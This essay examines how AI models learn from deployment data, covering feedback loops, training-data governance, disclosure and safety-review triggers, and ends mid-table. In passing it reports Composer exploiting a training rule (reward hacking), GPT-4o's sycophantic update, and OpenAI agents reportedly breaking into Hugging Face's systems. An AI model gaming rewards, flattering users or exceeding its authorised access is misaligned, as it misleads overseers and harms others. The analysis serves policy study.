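The *Composer 2 Technical Report* is the fullest account of any Composer model. Its main text covers training methods, accuracy, cost and coding behaviour but contains no safety evaluation. It describes the model as Cursor trained it in simulation, before live updates changed it. Cursor's post on live training does not mention a safety document for individual checkpoints, and its later announcement of Composer 2.5 does not discuss live training. When Cursor launched Composer 2, it also did not disclose that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users discovered this, and a Cursor co-founder conceded that the omission was "a miss", The Indian Express reported.

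Cursor's data have also entered models with a more conventional release schedule. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) covers the July 2026 launch of the first model that SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, trained with Cursor. According to Cursor, the training data included trillions of tokens from developers' interactions with agents. The news site Forkast reported that the model launched without a model card or any safety benchmarks. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is now available and discloses supplemental training on "anonymized Cursor workflow data". The results in the card for the next version, Grok 4.6, come from the final deployed checkpoint unless SpaceXAI notes otherwise. Composer has no final checkpoint while live training continues, so such a card would be out of date within hours.

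Cursor's engineers wrote in their post on Tab that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) called Tab the first successful use of this kind of live training in a production service. OpenAI's GPT-5 router also learns continuously, but it is a narrower case.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, trained on how their staff work. A bank and a games studio could then have models with different training histories, and a single safety report or a benchmark from Cursor's own engineering team would show little about how each model had changed.

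## How do models come to depend on data that nobody declared?

Cursor deliberately uses its users' sessions to train the next Composer, but other training loops form without anyone planning them. A software team can usually list what its program relies on, because the code has to name every library it loads. Code that reads training data doesn't have to name the people or systems that produced the data, so a model can depend on a source that nobody has listed and that nobody can therefore approve or examine.

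In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning adds technical debt in the data and in the connections between systems, where the usual checks on code don't reach. Technical debt is the software term for the extra work that moving quickly now creates later.

### Five hidden dependencies

A direct feedback loop arises when a model influences the selection of its own future training data. Cursor's Tab, for instance, learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions, but gets no feedback on those it withholds. If it wrongly stops offering some kind of edit, its data will no longer contain the acceptances that could correct the mistake. Sculley and colleagues recommend adding some randomness to the model's behavior, or keeping part of the data free from its influence.

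In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. One model might choose the products on a shop's web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. Better reviews bring more clicks on the products, and the first model learns from those clicks as if its own choices had improved. The systems can belong to different companies. A bug in one investment firm's trading model can change its bids, and those bids move the prices that a rival's model learns from.

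An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's developers knowing. Suppose a shop's fraud model writes its scores to a log file, and the refunds team starts using them to decide which claims to check. When the fraud team later rescales the scores, the refunds team checks different claims, and neither team knows why.

A data dependency is unstable when the input's behaviour changes over time. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a wrongly calibrated input. The model using it has learned to compensate, so its predictions get worse when someone quietly corrects the input. A team can protect itself by using a frozen copy of the input until it has tested the new version.

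An underused dependency is an input that adds almost nothing to a model but can still cause a failure. In another of the paper's examples, a company changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new numbers as inputs to the model. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and predictions for older products go wrong. Engineers can find such inputs by removing each one in turn and measuring the effect.

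Ordinary software tools miss all five because they inspect code. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, checks that the functions a program calls exist, and static analysis traces such links without running the program. But here the code that uses the data can be correct and unchanged. A compiler treats a column of numbers the same whether a person typed it or a model predicted it. Testing each part separately doesn't solve this either, because a model mixes its inputs, so a change to one can alter the effect of the others. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, in which each change had looked beneficial on its own, fits this pattern.

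Sculley and colleagues describe a tool that lets engineers label data sources and then checks the labels automatically, and they suggest access controls to keep out undeclared consumers. Both measures work only inside an organisation that controls the data. They also warn that feedback loops are harder to detect when they act gradually, as can happen when a developer rarely updates a model. Infrequent updates do, however, give reviewers more time.

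### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of models that change the data they learn from. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In its example, a bank charges a loan applicant more interest because its model predicts a high risk of default, and the extra interest makes default more likely.

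Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution depends on the model, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as *D*(θ), the data that appear after a developer deploys a model with parameters θ. The loss ℓ(*Z*; θ) measures the model's error on an example *Z*. A model θₛ is a stable point if

θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₛ).

The model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

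These invented numbers for the bank follow one of the paper's simpler examples. Suppose 60% of a group of applicants would default if the bank treated them as average by predicting a 50% risk, and each percentage point that the prediction rises above 50% adds 0.2 points to the actual default rate. The first model learns to predict 60%, which raises the actual rate to 62%. The second predicts 62%, and the rate rises to 62.4%. The predictions settle at 62.5%, where they exactly match a default rate that they helped to raise.

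Retraining settled because the data responded only weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and the higher it is, the less the best model moves when the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever this is below 1. In the bank example, the gap falls to a fifth each time, from 2.5 points to 0.5 and then 0.1.

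If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app would behave this way if every driver avoided the road it predicted would be busy.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good model. *Performative Prediction* shows that a stable model may not have the lowest loss once its effect on the data is counted, although it will be close to the model that does if the loss is strongly convex and the data respond weakly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which the only stable model is the worst one available by that measure.

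The 2020 theorem doesn't cover large language models, because a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can converge without that condition, given a slightly different assumption about how the data respond to the model. Whether any chatbot meets that assumption is an empirical question, and the lack of a guarantee is not evidence that its behaviour will drift.

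### Two answer styles that users like equally

A small model shows how drift can happen without any preference among users. Suppose a chatbot answers in one style 60% of the time and in another 40% of the time, and users like both equally. After each retraining, the first style's new share is

*p*′ = *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²),

where *p* is its old share. The first round gives 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. The second gives 84% and the third 96%.

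The squares come from assuming that an answer's chance of getting into the training data is proportional to how common its style already is. A developer would produce exactly this rule by generating two answers to each prompt and keeping them only if they share a style, on the theory that agreement is a sign of quality. Out of 100 prompts, 36 would give two answers in the first style, 16 would give two in the second, and 48 would give one of each, which the developer throws away. The first style then makes up 36 of the remaining 52 pairs. The rule also holds only if the new model reproduces the mix of styles in its training data.

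Without the selection step, the share would stay at 60% because approval would be equal. The developer can also limit the drift by taking half of each round's data from a fixed source that keeps the original 60/40 mix and that the model has never influenced.

| Round | All answers kept | Only matching pairs kept | Half matching pairs, half fixed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
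| 1 | 60% | 69% | 65% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 68% |
| 3 | 60% | 96% | 71% |
| Long run | 60% | 100% | 75% |

With matching pairs alone, retraining leaves the share unchanged only at 0%, 50% and 100%. The 50% point is fragile. A share of 51% becomes 52%, then 54%, then 58%, so a small accident at the start decides which style wins. The theorem requires each retraining to shrink the gap, but near 50% each retraining roughly doubles it.

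An A/B test wouldn't catch the change, because users like the new version just as much as the old one. Counting the styles would catch it, but someone would have to think to do that.

### Do such loops narrow what people choose?

Recommender systems have run on loops of this kind for years. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users and compared systems trained once with systems retrained at every step on behaviour that earlier recommendations had shaped. Repeated training made users' choices more alike but left users no better off. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices the system had homogenised most. Chaney and colleagues also point out that test data collected from users of an existing recommender favour new systems that resemble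 it.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) examines how one person's interests might change. In its simulation, a user's interest in an item rises after a click and falls when the user ignores it. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's interests drove them to extremes faster than systems that had to learn about the user, and random recommendations did so most slowly. Under these assumptions, a more accurate recommender can make the narrowing worse. Random exploration often helps, but it can also backfire by revealing the items that hook the user fastest. Jiang and colleagues found that a steady supply of new items can prevent the problem, because the system then never has to show any one item indefinitely.

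Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, ran a more realistic simulation. They started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, and retrained eight kinds of recommender every month for two simulated years. At the end, users who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied consumption. But within each run, individual variety fell month after month, a trend that a comparison at a single moment would have missed. Popular products gained heavily in the Amazon simulation, while the Last.fm simulation changed much less.

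Variety fell at every rate of adoption, including zero, where simulated users ignored the recommendations completely, so the recommenders were not the only cause. The simulated users' own choices leaned towards popular items and things they had bought before, which could explain the fall at zero adoption. Barlacchi and colleagues also report that some experiments with real users found broader individual choices and others found narrower ones.

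For chatbots, the closest evidence comes from *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), which models a group of users who consult an AI that has learned from them. A user who treats the AI as an independent source counts her own opinion twice, once directly and once through the AI. With *N* participants including the AI, the group becomes confident in a false belief when (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1, where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each user and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues note, however, that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, which makes the condition harder to meet than this example suggests.

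They then studied about 838,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected through a site that offered free access to ChatGPT's models. On the main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages took a downward turn after each of the three model updates they could test. But over the whole period, variety on these topics fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users found declines on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers did not know whether OpenAI had trained on these conversations. They call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

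### Models as sources for other models

Language models can acquire undeclared dependencies in three ways that Google's engineers would have recognised in 2015.

Logs from one product can be used to train another, as Cursor's were for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI chose and declared that source, but the snapshot of Cursor's codebase ended up in the same model's training data by accident.

Text written by models can also enter training data through the web, when people publish a chatbot's answers and another developer's software collects the page. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that DeepSeek trained the underlying base model only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the paper acknowledges that the base model may have learned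 from them indirectly. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). That denial is compatible with indirect learning from the web, which DeepSeek described as common to most language models.

Hidden feedback loops can form between companies. If user ratings have made ChatGPT more flattering and its users post its answers online, a competitor's model may learn some of that flattery from those posts without receiving any ratings itself. OpenAI cannot trace all the copies, and the competitor cannot reliably tell which pages a model wrote. Searching the competitor's own usage logs would not reveal where the flattery came from.

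The third way is through synthetic data, which developers control much more closely. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, reports that DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million synthetic examples. Early variants of R1 wrote the reasoning examples, and the older model V2.5 wrote the rest. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company reused V3's non-reasoning data to train the released R1, so R1 learned from answers written by V2.5. DeepSeek also used V3 to filter some of R1's reasoning examples, so V3 influenced what R1 learned.

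None of these accounts shows that V2.5 had trained on its users' conversations. But if an older model has trained on such conversations, later models can pick up its habits even when the developer never gives them a user's words. If the tenant with the broken boiler deletes her chat after the model has trained on it, synthetic letters that the model has written since can still enter later datasets. One person's effect on those letters would usually be tiny, but a tendency that millions of ratings had reinforced could be large. A record that described the letters only as "synthetic data" would omit this history.

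### The goblins in GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a habit passed from one setting to later models. The company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

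After GPT-5.4 came out, the number of mentions rose again, and OpenAI traced many of them to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in its other responses. To find the cause, researchers compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

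OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy setting, but goblin mentions also rose outside that setting, by nearly the same proportion. The company suggests that the habit spread through a loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, some of its answers become fine-tuning examples, and training on them strengthens the habit further. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many of the creature words. The model used them more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

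There is good evidence that the Nerdy reward originally caused the habit. The evidence that fine-tuning examples passed it to GPT-5.5 is weaker, because OpenAI published no comparison of the model trained with and without them. Either way, GPT-5.5 inherited the habit from a feature it didn't have. In Sculley and colleagues' terms, its fine-tuning dataset looks like an undeclared consumer of the Nerdy reward.

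The goblin case only partly supports the claim that deployment-derived data escapes review. OpenAI designed the faulty reward itself, as an explicit training objective for style, and does not cite users' ratings as a cause. Usage data helped the investigation, since user complaints prompted the first check and live traffic pointed to the Nerdy setting. OpenAI knew it had rewarded the style but failed to trace where the results had gone.

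OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5, which was already in testing, it added an instruction to suppress those words. Filtering was possible because the habit consisted of words that a program can search for, though the list had to grow to include raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Models can also pass on traits through data that looks innocuous, and a word search would not find those traits.

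### What Article 15(4) asks of systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, available on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems, a category that includes uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. If these systems "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service", their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that possibly biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures. Article 15(4) sets no numerical limit and prescribes no test.

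It fits cases like the bank's credit model. Article 15(3) separately requires developers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy, but accuracy would not reveal this loop, because at the stable point the bank predicts a 62.5% default rate and observes exactly that. The bank could find the loop by offering some randomly chosen applicants from the group the terms it gives average customers, since only 60% of them would default.

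The rule is harder to apply to the other cases. A general chatbot or coding assistant falls outside the rule unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose. A developer that retrains its model offline and sells each result as a new version could argue that no version continues to learn, and the paragraph doesn't settle the point. An answer style that grows from 60% to 96% is lopsided but not necessarily biased against anyone. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal challenges and shortcomings in the Article 15 rules more generally.

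Article 15(4) is least certain to cover loops that run through other companies' systems. Another sentence of the article requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or "other systems", which might include these loops. But the sentence on feedback loops concerns a system's outputs influencing future inputs, and a developer can do little to measure text that leaves its service and returns through the web.

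*Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, the appliedAI Institute's engineering guide to the article, recommends monitoring loops within a developer's own service with techniques such as anomaly detection, which flags unusual changes. As with Cursor's checkpoints, the changes need to be measured against a fixed baseline. In the example where half the data comes from a fixed source, an alarm set to a ten-point change from the previous version would never go off, but one that measured the change from the original 60% would go off in the third round.

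## Who decides which user data a model learns from?

Article 15(4) makes the developer of a high-risk system responsible for its feedback loops, but several teams at the company can help choose the user data that goes into training. The choice involves at least five decisions: which products and users are eligible, which of their conversations to keep, what counts as a good outcome in a conversation, how much weight to give the resulting signal relative to others, and when to stop using the data or the signal.

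Deciding whose data is eligible for training is openly a policy choice. A company that wants to train on a new group of customers has to rewrite its terms, as GitHub did in 2026, and anyone can see the change. Defining a good outcome is also a policy choice, though the definition is often written as code, as in Cursor's formula for Tab. The weight given to users' approval is a single number, but it determines how much that approval can override the company's own standards. Filters for duplicates and spam look purely technical, and many are. Dropping data is a legal matter when a user deletes a chat, a technical matter when the data come from an outdated model, and a policy matter when a signal has made the model behave badly.

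### The rules behind InstructGPT

The most useful public account of such rules is more than four years old. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

OpenAI took user prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out its models, where a recurring notification told customers that their data could train further models. It left out customers using its models in their own live products. The researchers removed near-duplicates by checking for prompts that shared a long opening, kept at most 200 prompts per user ID, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. They also split the data by user, so that no user supplied prompts for both training and testing.

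The cap of 200 affects whose needs the model is trained on, even though it looks like a minor technical detail. Suppose one customer sends 50,000 prompts and 300 others send 100 each. The one customer would supply 62.5% of the data without the cap and less than 1% with it.

The researchers and about 40 contractors decided what counted as a good answer, and users had no say. The contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, following instructions from the researchers, who settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one contractor. The researchers suspected that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions partly because they had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

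Ouyang and colleagues asked whose preferences they had trained the model to follow. They named the contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and themselves. Customers also influenced the model, because their prompts determined what it practised on. Most of these customers came off a waiting list that OpenAI had started with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks. The researchers noted that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people might not want. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

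InstructGPT's training data were tiny by current standards, with about 31,000 user prompts in the reinforcement learning stage. Publishing the rules for selecting user data is easier for a research project of that size than for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Still, the rules fit into a paragraph, and outsiders can use them to work out how much influence one heavy user could have.

### What companies disclose now

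The best source on current practice is an annual index that researchers at several American universities have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether they have disclosed particular facts about their flagship models. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's, from public documents, then gave every company a chance to respond.

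On average, companies met 31% of the indicators on how they acquire training data and 67% of those on how the model should behave. The gap was wider at OpenAI and Anthropic. The table combines the scores with entries from the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, *Anthropic Transparency Report* and *Google Transparency Report*, all hosted by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

| Disclosure | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) |
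|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition (12 indicators) | 8% | 25% | 33% |
| Model behaviour policy (4 indicators) | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Main products whose usage data trained the model | No | No | No |
| How users learn of this use | No | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer carries out its data filtering | No | No | No |

OpenAI's "No" for informing users concerns only o3, for which the company answered "Not disclosed". Its help pages do tell ChatGPT users that it may train on their conversations. Users can therefore learn that their chats are eligible for training, but not whether o3 trained on any chats like theirs.

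The three companies describe their filtering in general terms. OpenAI calls its filtering "rigorous", Google lists deduplication along with safety and quality filters, and Anthropic mentions deduplication and classification. None states a cap per user or a rule for choosing among the conversations that pass the filters. Anthropic's disclosures had changed little a year later. *Claude Opus 5*, the AI Accountability Lab's outside assessment of Anthropic's published training data summary for that model, found that the summary did not list the services from which the company collects user data.

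Google withholds details for security reasons, arguing that they would help attackers poison the data by planting examples that change a model's behaviour. This is plausible for exact filters, since an attacker who knew of a 200-prompt cap would open more accounts. But the argument is much weaker for the names of the products that supplied data, and it does not apply to the job title of the person who approved their use. The entries for Anthropic mostly cite competitive advantage, which is a reason for secrecy whether or not the data was well chosen.

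IBM met every indicator on data acquisition, so full disclosure is possible for some developers. But IBM's result is poor evidence of what OpenAI could easily disclose, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses and reports that it lacks information about how they use its models. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers made the test harder by introducing 55 new indicators and tightening others.

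The 100 indicators omit two of the most important facts, how much weight user reactions carry in training and who approved the selection of user data, so a developer could get a perfect score without disclosing either. The closest indicator is for disclosing an organisation chart of the staff who develop and release the model, and only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed one.

### Who appears to hold each decision

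Outsiders have to piece the roles together from privacy notices, research papers and interviews with staff, so the second column of this table is partly inference.

| Decision | Who appears to hold it | What companies have documented | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible products and users | Privacy and legal staff, with product teams | The terms themselves | Who approves a change |
| Conversations to keep | Post-training researchers | InstructGPT's researchers set their own filters | The rules and their owners at current chatbots |
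| What counts as good | Researchers, contractors and, where ratings count, users | Broad criteria at Anthropic; an example reward for Cursor's Tab | Most instructions to contractors |
| Weight of the signal | Post-training researchers, perhaps with product teams | OpenAI's statement that weights shape the model | The weights and who signs them off |
| When to drop data or a signal | Legal staff for deletion; researchers or managers otherwise | Anthropic's retention factors; OpenAI's withdrawal of faulty rewards | Any standing rule for retiring a signal |

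Contractors appear to have less discretion than their role suggests. According to Stanford CRFM, Anthropic's contractors choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour from the model. Anthropic has published instructions for such work in past research, but the Index's scorers could not tell whether it still uses them. Where a company trains on user ratings, users do some of the contractors' work without instructions.

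Press reports are the main source of information about behaviour teams. OpenAI's Model Behavior team could raise a concern about the GPT-4o update, but it apparently could not make the final decision. The reports do not establish who set the weight on user ratings.

Large developers sometimes involve several departments in decisions about data. Google consulted its legal, data, security, ethics and research teams over several rounds on how to pay and treat the people who label data for it. It then tried the new policies on a few projects before extending them to the whole organisation. Google's submission to the Index describes no similar process for selecting user conversations, although one might exist.

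Companies only partly document how long they keep user data and how they delete it. Anthropic decides how long to keep the data based on, among other things, how long they are useful for future models, how long the models trained on them stay in service, and how long it may need them to explain a model's behaviour. The last criterion would help reviewers, who can't trace a model's habit back to deleted data, but it also gives the company a reason to keep personal conversations for longer. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, did not explain whether or how a deletion request removes a user's data from the training corpus.

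### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

Identifiable people are responsible for the written objectives for the same models. OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec. The company published the first version in May 2024 and invited public comments, and in 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people on its contents and adopted some changes as a result. Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution. The version released in January 2026 lists the philosopher Amanda Askell as its main author, and Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models to comment on drafts.

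Neither process gives outsiders a vote, and Anthropic chose most of the people it consulted. But readers can quote a sentence they dislike from either document and argue for a different one. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done that with the weight on thumbs-up ratings in April 2025, because the company had not published that weight.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both cover how a model should treat users, and both warn against flattery. Neither sets rules for which users' conversations may become training data, or for how much users' approval should count. They affect learning from users indirectly, by shaping the standard that a grader applies. OpenAI intended the Model Spec partly as guidance for the researchers and contractors who produce its training data. Anthropic uses Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against written principles, and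 its constitution lists privacy and individual wellbeing among the values Claude may need to weigh.

This influence is strongest when the developer keeps only a user's request and has its own grader score new answers. If the developer instead trains on the tenant's thumbs-up, the answer is judged by her standard, and she has probably never read the Model Spec. The Spec then governs her effect on the model only if another reward signal enforces it strongly enough.

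A published objective does not show how strongly the developer trained for it. The Model Spec's advice against sycophancy did not prevent the GPT-4o update, but it gave users a public standard by which they could call the update a failure. No such standard exists for the mix of conversations that a developer selects.

### The case for leaving it to engineers

The most practical argument for delegation is speed, since a committee could not usefully approve each batch of data in a cycle as short as Composer's. The volume of data is another argument, because software has to select it, and the engineers who wrote that software are usually the first to see it go wrong.

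They may also be the only people who can tell why. Cursor had a rule of discarding invalid tool calls, which Composer learned to exploit. A lawyer or policy adviser asked to approve that rule would probably have found nothing wrong with it. Requiring senior approval for every filter could even make training less safe if it delayed repairs of this kind or got managers used to signing forms they did not understand.

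The argument against delegation is that each team can make a sensible decision while nobody is responsible for the combined effect. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 conversations come from business accounts and 600 from consumer accounts, and 100 of the consumer conversations are with people seeking emotional support. The legal team excludes the business accounts, as customers' contracts require. A researcher then keeps only rated conversations, because the others carry no clear signal. If people seeking support rate 10% of their conversations and other consumers rate 2%, each group supplies ten of the 20 conversations that remain.

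| Stage | Conversations left | Share from people seeking support |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 10% |
| After the legal exclusion | 600 | 17% |
| After keeping only rated ones | 20 | 50% |

Half of the training signal now comes from a group that made up a tenth of the conversations. Nobody chose that share, and neither team would notice it by checking its own step, because the exclusion and the filter both worked as intended. A product team could then increase the weight on ratings without knowing who submitted most of them.

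A company can reasonably let engineers choose methods, such as how to detect a duplicate or parse a session. It is hard to defend also delegating the definition of a good outcome and the weight given to users' approval, because these choices partly determine what the model will treat as a good answer. The company could make one named person responsible for the combined result, with the power to reject it. This would take little time if that person approved the rules and limits, and reviewed the data again only when its mix moved outside them.

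The owner would need to see what the data contain before and after each filter. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues published only the breakdown after filtering. Contractors sorted those prompts by use, and 45.6% asked the model to generate text, while 8.4% were chat. The same breakdown of the prompts the researchers filtered out would have shown whether their rules changed the mix.

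## Which changes to a model trigger a safety review?

Safety rules for AI models already contain triggers for review. A company may have to reassess its risks when it releases a new model, uses much more computing power, or finds in testing that a model can do something dangerous. A limit on how far the mix of training data may shift before someone has to review it is also a trigger. For data taken from deployment, it matters whether a new data source or reward signal counts as one too.

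### Thresholds in company frameworks

The largest developers have voluntary frameworks for the most severe risks. Most define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and use evaluations to determine whether a model has crossed one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, at which it could open unprecedented ones. The framework applies to a new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. An incremental update qualifies if it brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability.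 A new reward signal therefore doesn't trigger the framework by itself, even if it greatly changes the model's manner. The rule for updates is somewhat circular, since OpenAI can discover an unexpected increase only by testing an update it had no reason to test.

These triggers may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The title refers to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

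Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, also has capability thresholds, two of them for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it adds Risk Reports, which describe the safety of Anthropic's models at the time of publication. When Anthropic announced version 3 in February 2026, it planned to publish one every three to six months. Scheduled reports can cover any changes since the last report, including those that came from users' data, if someone looks for them.

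The policy also mentions training data directly, which is unusual. Under its threshold for AI that can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic lists a plan to log all critical development activities and have AI systems search the logs for problems, including training processes or data "out of line with the public Constitution" for Claude. This check would be ongoing and need no trigger. For now it is mainly an ambition, because Anthropic sets out such plans more fully in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls "not hard commitments".

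Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to warn that a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's rule that once a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. Under this rule, an update that left the model below the threshold would not go to these bodies, whatever data it used.

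Some earlier policies had triggers that came closer to covering training on user data. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for a new evaluation after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Both used elapsed time because nobody had a good measure of how much post-training had changed a model. Many small updates would eventually have triggered a review, but a change in tone could still have passed because the assessments tested for dangerous capabilities.

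A trigger based on computing power works much less well here. An early version of OpenAI's framework called for evaluations at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to a forum summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Suppose a model took 10²⁶ operations to train and each retraining on user ratings takes 10²⁴. Without gains in efficiency, doubling the total would take 100 retrainings, or more than eight years at one a month.

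### "Substantially modified" models in law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined this explanation. One of the chapter's examples is further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities or propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways). A company that makes such a change on purpose must finish the new assessment before it offers the changed model. Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

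The EU chapter comes closest of these rules to covering a change like the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, though the update came before the chapter. The word "propensities" covers a model's character as well as its abilities. But the trigger depends on the effect of the new data, which the company must already have measured or have grounds to expect. The company would also have to link the change to one of the chapter's large-scale risks, such as harmful manipulation. Flattery might qualify, though a company could reasonably argue that it doesn't.

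California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training on user data therefore counts toward the threshold, but once a model has passed it, further training doesn't change whether the law covers the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must describe how they decide that a modification is substantial. They therefore have much of the control over what triggers a new report, and a company could define a substantial modification by capability alone.

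SB 53's definition of harm further narrows which changes trigger a review. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Slightly worse chatbot advice, given to millions of people in separate conversations, would not meet this definition even if the total harm were large.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so what counts as a substantial modification matters there too. The same question arises under Illinois' SB 315 wherever its duties depend on a model being new or modified.

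OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, links the state rules to the company's own. It covers models deployed externally and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, some used only inside the company. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. If OpenAI judges modifications by the Preparedness Framework, a legal duty that seems to apply to any substantial change will in practice depend mostly on capability.

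| Rule | What starts a review | Is a new data source or reward signal enough? |
|---|---|---|
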